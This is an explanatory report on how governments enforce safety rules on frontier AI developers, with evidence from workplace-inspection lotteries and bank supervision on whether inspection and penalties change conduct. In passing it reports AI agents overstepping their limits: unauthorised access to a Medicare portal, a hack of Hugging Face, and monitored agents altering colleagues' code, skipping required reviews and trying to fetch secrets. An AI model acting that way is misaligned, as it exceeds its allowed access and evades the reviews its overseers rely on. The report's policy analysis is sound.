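# Making AI developers comply with safety rules: evidence on enforcement and voluntary commitments, and how to fund inspection

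## The rules AI developers face, and how a change in compliance is measured

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of the few that exist. Governments worry that such models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could act outside their operators' control. Since 2024, several governments have written rules for frontier developers. Most of the rules concern process. A developer has to test its models for dangerous capabilities, publish a plan for what it will do if it finds them (usually called a safety framework), and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

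Governments have three tools for getting companies to comply with safety rules. Formal enforcement means that a public body checks what companies do and has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Guidance is a regulator's advice on how to meet a duty. A company may be penalized for failing to meet the duty, but not for ignoring the advice. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law doesn't require a company to make or keep.

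The three overlap in practice, and the label on a document can mislead. By August 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed the European Union's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Signing is voluntary, but the labelling duties the code covers are law whether or not an organisation signs, so the code works as guidance. A company's promise to test models for dangerous capabilities has no legal duty behind it in a country with no law on the subject, even where the company uses much the same words.

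An inspectorate is a public body, or part of one, whose staff check whether companies comply with rules. They compare companies' documents with the rules, interview employees, test products or visit sites, order corrections, and refer serious cases to whoever can impose a penalty. For frontier models, the closest equivalent is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the Office's first step under the EU's AI Act is a binding request for information, which must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also hear complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry.

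Other public bodies examine frontier models but are not inspectorates in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests models before their release. It has no statutory power to require this testing, so its access depends on developers' agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the UK's AI minister said that the government had spent the previous weeks working with the developers and the US government to retain that access (Narayan, 2026).

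### The regimes in December 2026

Australia is the latest country to promise a regulator. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government announced six duties on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. Despite the title, the duties were not yet law. There was no bill text when they were announced, and the government expected to legislate in early 2027. The table compares the plan with existing regimes.

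| Regime | What frontier developers have to do | Who checks | What the checker may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; enforcement powers over models since 2 August 2026 | All model providers: keep documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data. Providers of the most advanced models: also address risks of large-scale harm | The AI Office | By Mondaq's account: information, its own evaluation of the model, corrective measures, limits on availability; the Commission can fine |
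| California, SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments; the Attorney General can sue for penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act; in force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces | Incident reports; the Attorney General can sue for penalties |
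| UK, AI Security Institute | Nothing by law; developers give access by agreement | The Institute's own staff test models | Nothing |
| US, Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Nothing by law; developers sign testing agreements by choice | CAISI's own staff test models | Nothing |
| Australia; legislation expected in early 2027 | By Mills's account: keep models secure, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, report significant incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, update practices | A planned AI safety regulator | Not settled; the government has promised penalties |

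Illinois' SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at the same companies.

The laws differ in which companies they cover. The EU Act presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding class if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company can therefore be required to do a full risk assessment under the EU Act while having no duties under California's law.

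The content of the duties differs too. According to Help Net Security, the EU Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale harms, including incidents with nuclear, radioactive, chemical or biological material, cyber attacks, models that escape human control, and models that manipulate people or endanger their fundamental rights. An inspector can ask how a developer has dealt with each of these. California leaves more to the developer, which writes its own framework and then has to follow it. Whoever checks compliance there largely compares a company with its own promises, which are easy to keep if they are vague.

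The European powers also have a gap. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers over AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, where the same company or group made both the product and the underlying model. For the *model* itself, it describes only requests for information and evaluations. Most frontier developers sell a chatbot built on their own model, so the Office can probably inspect their premises. It is much less clear whether an inspector who came about the chatbot could also ask about an unreleased model in training, and a good part of the risk that worries governments arises before release.

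California and New York have enforcers but very little inspection. Developers send reports, and a state lawyer can sue if one is missing or false. California's law, SB 53, doesn't provide for any inspectors. This still counts as formal enforcement because the state can impose a penalty, but it relies on the company's own reports, the press and employees who come forward to find violations. SB 53 protects some of those employees against retaliation.

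#### The British amendment

The UK may soon gain a power of its own through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, though commentators disagree about how large that power would be. The bill deals with the cyber defences of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan said only that ministers were considering how the bill could cover loss of control of AI, and how operators could identify and report near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, said the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that even a duty to report incidents might fall on the victims, the operators of essential services, rather than on the AI companies.

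A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, a businessman whose firm uses AI agents, quotes the clause. The government could gather information about an incident if it was caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The clause would not cover near misses, which companies would report voluntarily, if at all.

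Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more widely, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and apply sanctions if they refused. On this reading, the bill would reach these companies through the supply chain. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

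Smith argues that the bill goes too far, and Miller that it does not go far enough. Their accounts are partly compatible, since a clause can have a narrow trigger and still give ministers wide discretion once triggered. The government's stated purpose fits the narrower account better, as does an exchange in the Commons debate in late November. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, he said, according to Miller, that he might have to write to her. A government that planned to inspect foreign laboratories would presumably have had an example ready. The secondary legislation will settle the matter, but it had not been published.

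The Lords had added the clause and the Commons had debated it, but on 30 November the government was still only planning to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Planners can reasonably assume that Britain will have a power to ask questions after an incident, and that routine inspection of developers would need another statute. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, seems to want something like routine inspection. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports him telling MPs the same day that he would seek international agreement on swift incident reporting by developers and on checks by independent experts. This is an aim for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and does not bind any company.

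#### Federal bills in the United States

Bills in Congress could add American rows to the table or remove some of them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part. That would give federal testers the compulsory access that CAISI lacks. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, a House bill from the same month, would stop states from enforcing much of their own AI law for some years. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

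### Telling whether a rule changed conduct

If a company's record improves the year after an inspection, the inspection may be the cause, but so may several other things. Most of the difficulty in this field is in ruling those out.

Compliance means doing what a rule or commitment requires, which is different from achieving the safety outcome the rule is for. Under SB 53, a developer complies by publishing a framework, following it and reporting incidents, while the outcome legislators wanted is the absence of a catastrophe. A company can publish everything on time and still train an agent that breaks into somebody's servers, or it can neglect its reports for years without hurting anyone. A study that finds better compliance is therefore evidence of greater safety only if separate evidence shows that the required conduct lowers the risk.

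Incident counts can mislead because companies that look harder for incidents find more. Miller writes that when staff at the firm HelmGuard began to monitor their own AI agents, they found the agents changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Miller doubts that anyone would have noticed without the monitoring. If a new rule had made HelmGuard start monitoring, its recorded near misses would have risen from none to several, and a careless analyst would conclude that the rule had made the firm more dangerous. Researchers who study factories can sometimes avoid this problem by using figures that do not depend on the inspector or on the firm's candour, such as deaths or compensation claims. No equivalent figures exist yet for AI developers.

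An inspection or penalty can change the conduct of the firm that receives it, which is called specific deterrence, or of other firms that hear of it, which is called general deterrence. Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones can measure only specific deterrence, and it gets even that wrong if the uninspected firms have also reacted to the news. If a heavy fine frightens every company in an industry into improving equally, a researcher will find no difference between the fined company and the rest, and may wrongly conclude that fines have no effect. To measure general deterrence, a researcher has to compare places or industries that differ in how strictly the authorities enforce the rules, or track the firms that were not fined from before they heard the news until after.

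#### When inspected firms look worse

Inspectors go where they expect trouble. This is good inspection practice, but it makes the effect of inspections hard to measure, because the inspected firms already differed from the others. A selection effect is the false impression of impact, in either direction, that such prior differences create. It can make inspections look less effective than they are. It usually makes voluntary programmes look more effective than they are, because careful firms are the most likely to join.

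Suppose an industry has 100 firms. Without inspections, 20 risky firms would each commit 10 violations a year, and the other 80, which are careful, would each commit 2. An inspection cuts a firm's violations by 30%. The agency has enough staff for 20 inspections and uses them all on the risky firms.

At the end of the year each inspected firm has 7 violations and each uninspected firm has 2. Inspected firms look three and a half times as bad. Yet every visit prevented 3 violations, 60 in all. The observed gap is the sum of the true effect and the gap that was there already:

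7 − 2 = (7 − 10) + (10 − 2)

or +5 = −3 + 8. The figure of −3 is the one that a policy-maker needs. The data contain only the 7 and the 2, because nobody ever observes what the inspected firms would have done without a visit.

Comparing each firm with its own past solves part of the problem, because risky firms are no longer compared with safer ones. But violations and accidents also vary from year to year by luck, and agencies tend to visit after a bad year. A firm that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a more ordinary one next, whatever anyone does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, suppose 100 identical firms each have an equal chance of having no accidents or four in any year, and an agency visits the 50 or so that had four. Those firms will average two accidents the next year, half as many as before, even if the visits had no effect.

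AI legislation is also following incidents. The breach of the Medicare portal led to the Australian plan, and Miller reports that the new clause in the British bill is widely attributed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If there are fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026, some of the drop would have happened without the new laws, though ministers will be tempted to credit them for it.

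#### What drawing lots achieves

Random assignment deals with both problems. If the agency chooses which firms to inspect by lottery, the inspected and uninspected groups will contain about the same proportion of risky firms. They will also contain about the same proportion of firms that have just had a bad year, which will drift back towards their average whether or not they are inspected. With enough firms, the only systematic difference between the groups is the inspection.

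In the industry of 100 firms, 20 randomly assigned visits would go, on average, to 4 risky firms and 16 careful ones. The inspected firms would then average 2.52 violations and the uninspected firms 3.6. That is 30% fewer, which matches the true effect of inspection. But these visits would prevent only about 22 violations, while the targeted ones prevented 60. An agency that cannot accept that can instead pick ten of the twenty risky firms at random, visit them, and compare their average of 7 violations with the other ten's average of 10. It would learn less about the careful firms, but it did not plan to visit those.

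Randomly choosing which firms to inspect does not turn a count of paperwork into a measure of safety. It also does not remove the problem of general deterrence, because firms that were not chosen may still hear about the inspections and change their behavior. Where inspections were not assigned at random, researchers look for an administrative rule that comes close to random selection, such as one that sends inspectors to firms just above a size limit but not to those just below it.

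Comparisons between countries need at least as much care. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, which may be right, but the UK had no statute on frontier models in force, so such a statute cannot explain its 7%. Other regulation might explain it, as might a company's decision to launch at home first. At most, the EU's AI Act could explain part of the four-percentage-point difference between the EU and the UK.

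### Why AI developers are hard to study

All of this assumes a large number of firms, but there are few frontier AI developers. Suppose there are six, and an inspectorate picks three at random for close inspection. There are 20 possible sets of three, so even if the inspected companies turned out to have the three best records, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. That only just meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and any weaker result would miss it. Six companies that watch one another closely are also about the worst setting for separating the effect of inspection on the inspected firms from its effect on their rivals.

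The harms that matter most are rare or have not happened, so a run of years without one is weak evidence of safety. If six developers went five years without causing a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate close to one in ten per developer per year, which no government would call safe. Smaller incidents are more frequent, but their number changes for reasons unrelated to enforcement. LBC reports that Burnham told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. If a safety law had taken effect on 1 November, a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that it sharply increased attacks.

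The rules are changing too quickly for the effect of each one to be judged separately. California's law took effect in January 2026 and the EU's enforcement powers over models in August. New York's act follows in January 2027, with Australian legislation expected soon after. Legislators also change rules they have already passed. Help Net Security notes that a package of amendments delayed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Since the same few companies sell in all these places, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. A developer that publishes a better safety framework in the spring of 2027 might be complying with New York's act, responding to the EU's AI Office, preparing for Australian legislation or keeping a public promise it made years before.

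An inspectorate can still make some useful measurements by randomizing within companies. It can choose at random which of a developer's safety claims to verify in a given quarter, or which month to examine each model, and so get dozens of comparisons from a few companies. It would learn about compliance this way, but very little about catastrophe. Evidence on larger effects, and on how penalties affect firms that only read about them, has to come from industries with hundreds or thousands of firms and many recorded injuries.

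## What inspections and penalties did in other industries

The most trustworthy evidence on inspections comes from American workplaces. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). Because the agencies can't visit every dangerous site, they have sometimes chosen sites at random. This lets researchers separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons a site would otherwise be chosen.

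### The Californian lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in hazardous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The margins of error are wide. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms; if so, they correspond to falls of roughly 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs.

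The Californian study used workers' compensation claims, whereas most earlier researchers had used the injury logs that OSHA makes employers keep. Levine (2012) testified to the House of Representatives that inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, which raises the number of injuries recorded, but that an inspection gives nobody a new reason to record a compensation claim or leave one out. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

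The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period that Levine's team examined. They found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

The study was not quite an experiment, however. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had randomly selected but not the full list it had selected from, so they had to find comparable firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size. For that reason, a US Department of Labor review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The sample was also limited to single-site firms, which had 34 employees on average.

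### The federal lottery, and why its results range from 3% to 9%

OSHA's own lottery was much larger. Its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, ranked workplaces by the injury rates they reported. Each year it put the worst 3,500 or so on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Each of OSHA's 81 local offices then entered how many sites it could inspect, and software randomly drew that many from the office's list. An inspector arrived unannounced, walked round looking for hazards, and discussed the findings with the managers. If there were violations, OSHA issued a citation and usually a fine a few weeks later.

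Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research, reports the result of an analysis the researchers specified in advance, covering 13,251 establishments in the lotteries of 2001 to 2010. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 at the time. Being drawn for inspection reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3% over four years. The p-value was 0.07, so luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 14. Arnold Ventures calls the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

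The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a much larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The data come from the same programme, and the estimates differ mostly because the 3% measures the effect of being drawn for inspection, while the 9% measures the effect of being inspected.

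These are different because OSHA never reached some of the workplaces it drew, and later inspected many that it had not drawn. The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues gives the share of each group that had received an inspection under the programme by the end of each year:

| Years after the lottery year | Drawn for inspection | Not drawn | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 18 |
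| 1 | 73% | 6% | 67 |
| 2 | 76% | 17% | 59 |
| 3 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 4 | 78% | 28% | 50 |

The gap averages about 50 points, so the lottery compares two groups that differ by about half an inspection per workplace, and the measured difference has to be roughly doubled to get the effect of one inspection. The effect of being drawn is 3.5% in the appendix, which makes about 7% per inspection. The remaining two points presumably come from the paper's statistical model, which is more elaborate than this division. Arnold Ventures' figure per inspected workplace is only 4%, because it adjusts for the drawn workplaces that OSHA did not inspect but not for the undrawn ones that OSHA inspected later.

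The 9% is therefore the better estimate of what an inspection does, but it isn't stronger evidence that inspections work, because it is calculated from the lottery result. That result, 3.5%, has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true effect of being drawn could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 7%, and scaling it up widens the range in proportion.

The researchers took unusual care. They chose a statistical model by running 500 simulations with made-up lotteries, without looking at which workplaces OSHA had drawn, and posted their plan in July 2015. Six months later they updated the plan to cover four years instead of three and adjusted the sample, for reasons that look sound. Still, when a result is this close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, small choices in the analysis can determine whether it meets that threshold.

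Another comparison in the appendix doesn't depend on the lottery. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cutoff for a list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. They had about 7% fewer serious injuries the following year, which works out at 22% fewer per inspection. Johnson and colleagues suggest this figure may be so much higher than 9% because it covers only the first year after the lottery year, and because workplaces near the cutoff may respond differently from the rest. Planners can be fairly confident that these inspections reduced injuries, but much less confident about whether the reduction was nearer 4% or 20%.

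Even on the lower estimate of injuries prevented, an inspection was worth more than the $3,400 it cost. The researchers estimated that a serious injury cost employers, workers and the rest of society $41,625 in 2005 prices. On Arnold Ventures' figure of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the benefit was about $33,000. On the published figure of 2.4, it was about $100,000. These amounts don't subtract what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

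### Choosing where to send inspectors

OSHA aimed its programme at workplaces with bad records. Johnson and colleagues tested whether this was the best use of its inspections. They trained machine-learning models on the lottery data to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and how many of those an inspection would prevent. They then estimated what OSHA would have achieved by sending the same number of inspectors to the workplaces with the highest predictions.

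Targeting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as the actual inspections did. Targeting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. According to The Regulatory Review, up to 16,000 fewer workers would have been injured.

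OSHA's rule performed worse partly because it selected workplaces using injury rates from two years earlier. Some of those workplaces had just had a bad year. Others had already dealt with the problem, or had hazards that an inspection would not change. The rule also ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, so it could miss a large plant with a moderate rate but many preventable injuries.

The models did at least as well when the researchers trained them on the lists for 2001 to 2006 only and applied them to those for 2007 to 2010. This tested whether the gain came from hindsight, since the original models learned from data that OSHA did not have when it drew up its lists. The estimate is still a simulation, and OSHA has not tried the method in a real programme.

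Adding inspections without targeting them may achieve little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator could not choose which factories received the extra visits. Compliance improved only slightly, and there was little effect on pollution.

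The researchers' explanation is that the regulator already had a good idea of which factories were worst. When it chose its own visits, it inspected about half of the factories less than once a year and might inspect the dirtiest ten times. Randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits it chose. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as a randomly assigned one.

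The two studies tested different ways of choosing which sites to inspect, so their findings on how well regulators choose conflict less than they seem to. OSHA followed a mechanical rule based on a few old figures, while Gujarat's inspectors used whatever they knew about each factory. In both places the choice of site mattered about as much as the number of visits. Gujarat's regulator gained little from doubling its visits, and OSHA could apparently have doubled the benefit of its inspections by choosing different sites for the same number of visits.

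### Firms that the inspector did not visit

These figures all concern workplaces that inspectors visited or, in Gujarat, were sent to visit, but an inspection may also affect other workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) used the federal lottery to test for this in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*. One extra inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries by 2.2% at the same firm's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7% at its other sites in the same region. The declines at other companies' workplaces nearby were small and could easily have been due to chance.

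OSHA gives a firm cited at one site a reason to warn its other sites. It can treat a violation as a repeat offence if another of the firm's sites was cited for breaking the same standard in the previous three years. The citation has no such consequence for a nearby competitor, which may not even know that the inspection took place.

The appendix to the 2023 paper contains a similar result. Workplaces just above the cutoff for a target list were much more likely to be inspected, but those that weren't inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards than workplaces just below the cutoff. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Johnson and colleagues draw, which is that the threat of inspection had no effect on safety. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so managers didn't know about the higher risk and could hardly react to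 it.

#### Publicity

In May 2009, OSHA also told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications, where other firms could see them. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimated the releases' effect on other workplaces.

Fined companies are not a random sample, so Johnson compared cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. OSHA had not published the cutoff, and there was no sign that companies or inspectors had adjusted fines to fall on one side of it. The two groups of companies were similar, but the chance of a press release jumped by 25 to 30 percentage points at the cutoff. Johnson then looked at later violations in the same sector near each fined company. He used only inspections that no event at the workplace had triggered, because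 a press release can prompt workers to complain, which would distort the results.

According to a summary by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, an OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres, with a smaller effect up to 50 kilometres away. Injuries also fell. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

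The estimate of 210 inspections is rough, because it depends heavily on the method of calculation. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative minimum of 40 for the same policy. The 73% reduction is also surprisingly high. The same draft cites research in which being inspected cut a workplace's own later violations by only 28% to 48%, and reading about a neighbour's fine would not be expected to have a larger effect than a visit. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the draft also found that nearby workplaces had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, a measure that doesn't depend on how strictly inspectors record violations.

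The publicity seems to have worked through employees. In the draft, compliance improved substantially in areas with strong unions but not at all where unions were weak. Workers with bargaining power can use news of a violation to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so managers would rather fix the hazards beforehand. The American Economic Association notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect. Customers can also matter. According to the Sanford School, Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations.

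OSHA still had to do many inspections to find the cases it publicised, because only about 1% led to fines above the cutoff for a press release. Johnson's result suggests that an agency wastes much of the value of a serious finding if it doesn't publicise it.

### Inspections that end without a penalty

Johnson reports in the 2017 draft that Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when an inspection by the US Environmental Protection Agency ended in a fine, violations fell substantially across the whole state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate. Shimshack and Ward think a fine changes the regulator's reputation by showing other plants that it is willing to punish. This is the best-known evidence against having inspectors who advise and never fine, which some governments would like.

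A survey of 233 manufacturing firms by Thornton and colleagues (2005) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Firms whose respondents could recall more examples of enforcement against other firms were more likely to report having improved their own environmental performance. But as Thornton and colleagues acknowledge, firms that already care about the environment may pay more attention to such news.

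Both findings concern the effect on other firms. The OSHA lotteries can't show whether the inspected firm itself improves without a penalty, because OSHA chose at random which firms to inspect but not which to fine, and each visit combined an outsider's list of hazards, advice on managing safety, a reminder to managers that safety matters, and usually a fine.

Between 2009 and 2013 the average OSHA inspection led to penalties of just over $4,600, according to Johnson's draft, and OSHA often reduced a fine if the employer corrected the violation immediately. Fines this small seem unlikely to account for the whole effect, especially since it lasted for years. Some of it probably came from the list of hazards and the prospect of a worse penalty next time. An inspectorate that can't impose penalties might therefore still improve the companies it visits, but it would probably have little effect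 on the others.

### Reviews of corporate crime

Workplace safety might be a special case, so research on corporate lawbreaking in general is also useful. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched the literature up to the summer of 2012 and found 265 qualifying studies, on offences from price-fixing to pollution. They sorted the studies by treatment: new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, milder measures such as warning letters, regulatory policy (which includes inspections), and combinations of these. They calculated an average effect for each group that had enough data.

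Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, two for regulatory policy and two for combinations of treatments. Punitive sanctions on their own had no significant effect on individuals, companies or regions, although there was more data on them than on new laws.

For companies, the results on regulatory policy conflict. Eight studies that compared groups found a large deterrent effect, averaging 0.87 standard deviations. Eighteen correlational studies found that more regulation went with slightly more offending, though this may have been chance. Simpson and colleagues wonder whether heavy regulation provokes defiance, but they call this conjecture. A simpler explanation would be that regulators pay more attention to companies that offend.

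Combined treatments, in which a regulator uses several tools at once, had better results. Across six studies of companies, the average correlation with less offending was 0.114 (p = 0.029), and the result for individuals was similar. This correlation is small, accounting for little more than 1% of the variation in offending. All the studies were cross-sectional, so they compared companies at a single moment and could not show whether the enforcement came before the better conduct. The combination may work, or regulators that use several tools may also be better in other ways.

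Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues analyzed 58 studies and 80 effect sizes in *What Works?* (2016). Among single treatments, only regulatory policy, such as inspection, deterred companies significantly, but not consistently. Combined treatments had a significant deterrent effect, as in the earlier review. Largely the same team did both reviews, so the second refines the first more than it independently confirms it.

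The evidence in the reviews is too weak to show that fines don't work. Most of the averages in the 2014 review rest on fewer than ten studies, few of which could rule out other explanations. The weaker designs also tended to find more favourable results, so the published record may overstate the effect of enforcement in some places and miss it in others. Both reviews came out before Johnson's work on press releases and the 2023 paper on the federal lottery, which have stronger designs than most of the studies they covered. For a decision about inspections, those two papers and the Gujarat experiment deserve more weight than an average of many weak studies.

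### What would have to be true of AI developers

The workplace results carry over best to duties that an inspector can verify. An OSHA press release that Johnson cites as an example described a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. An inspector can see both problems, and their well-known remedies prevent injuries. Similarly, an inspector can check whether an AI developer ran the tests that its safety framework promised, or who has access to an unreleased model. But nobody can yet inspect a laboratory and tell whether the next model will evade its operators' control. Enforcing the duties that an inspector can verify will improve safety only if meeting them reduces the risk.

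Workplaces in the federal lottery averaged more than four serious injuries a year, so an inspection that prevented 9% of them repaid its cost many times over. If inspections cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, 91% of the risk would remain. A government that wants a larger reduction would need more intensive oversight than occasional visits, as bank and nuclear supervisors provide.

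It is also unclear whether a visit would do as much for a frontier developer as for a factory. OSHA's visits were rare, and a site that no inspector has seen for years probably has some cheap improvements left to make. Frontier developers already deal with outside testers and journalists, who may have found the easy problems. But safety practice is much younger in AI than in manufacturing, so there may be more left to find. The OSHA studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

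News of a penalty would certainly reach other AI developers because there are so few of them. In that respect, general deterrence should work better than it did among factories, where an unpublicised inspection had no measurable effect on neighbouring firms. But the press releases Johnson studied told local managers something new, whereas AI developers already read about each other's failures, so publicity might influence them less. The effect of the press releases also depended on workers who could put pressure on their employer. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they are scarce and can leave for a rival, which could give them similar leverage if enough of them cared about the violation. A $40,000 fine would be negligible for a company with revenue in the billions, so its effect would depend almost entirely on publicity.

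An AI regulator could easily copy OSHA's treatment of repeat violations. In the federal inspection lottery, the clearest spillovers were within the same firm, and a frontier developer usually has several models and teams at work. If a regulator could count a failing in one model as a repeat offence when it turned up in another, the developer would have a reason to check all its models after a single inspection.

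## Continuous supervision of a few complex firms

Large banks and nuclear power plants resemble frontier AI developers more closely than factories do. Outsiders can't easily see what happens inside them, their worst failures are rare, and there are few enough of them for a government to watch each one continuously. A permanent team reads each firm's internal documents throughout the year and checks whether the firm has fixed the problems the team found earlier.

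### How bank supervisors work

In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of most large banks. Twelve regional Reserve Banks do the daily work, each with its own teams for the firms in its district. Until the early 1990s, supervisors typically examined a bank once a year and judged the quality of its loans on that date. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that supervisors now spend much of their time on how a large bank manages risk. They meet its managers frequently, analyse its internal reports and compare its methods with those of other banks.

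The team gives each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5. When it finds a weakness, it usually issues a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. Either document describes the problem and generally sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank then writes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can take public enforcement action, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

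The early steps are secret, so this system gives up the benefit that OSHA got from press releases. Banks have a special reason for secrecy that AI developers don't, because depositors might withdraw their money if they knew that supervisors were worried. An AI regulator would still need to keep some details from attackers, such as how to get round a model's safeguards, but it could publish the number of findings a developer had failed to fix on time.

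### What extra attention achieves

Supervisors spend two to three times as many hours on banks with poor ratings as on banks with the best rating, so a simple comparison would suffer from a selection effect. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's districts, which date from 1913, though the banking industry has changed greatly since. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would therefore be among the largest in St Louis but not in New York.

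Each district concentrates on its largest banks. The top five in a district, along with any others close in size to the fifth, received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. The researchers matched these banks with similar ones that were not among the largest in their districts. The published version of the study, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), concludes that the banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, without lower profits or slower growth.

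In the 2019 draft, the share of loans in serious arrears was 15–25% lower at the top-ranked banks. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which made a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The differences were larger in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage.

A bank that is large for its district might also face less competition and have more to lose from recklessness. Hirtle and colleagues found similar results when they compared banks with similar market shares and tried several other controls, but they acknowledge that they can't rule this explanation out.

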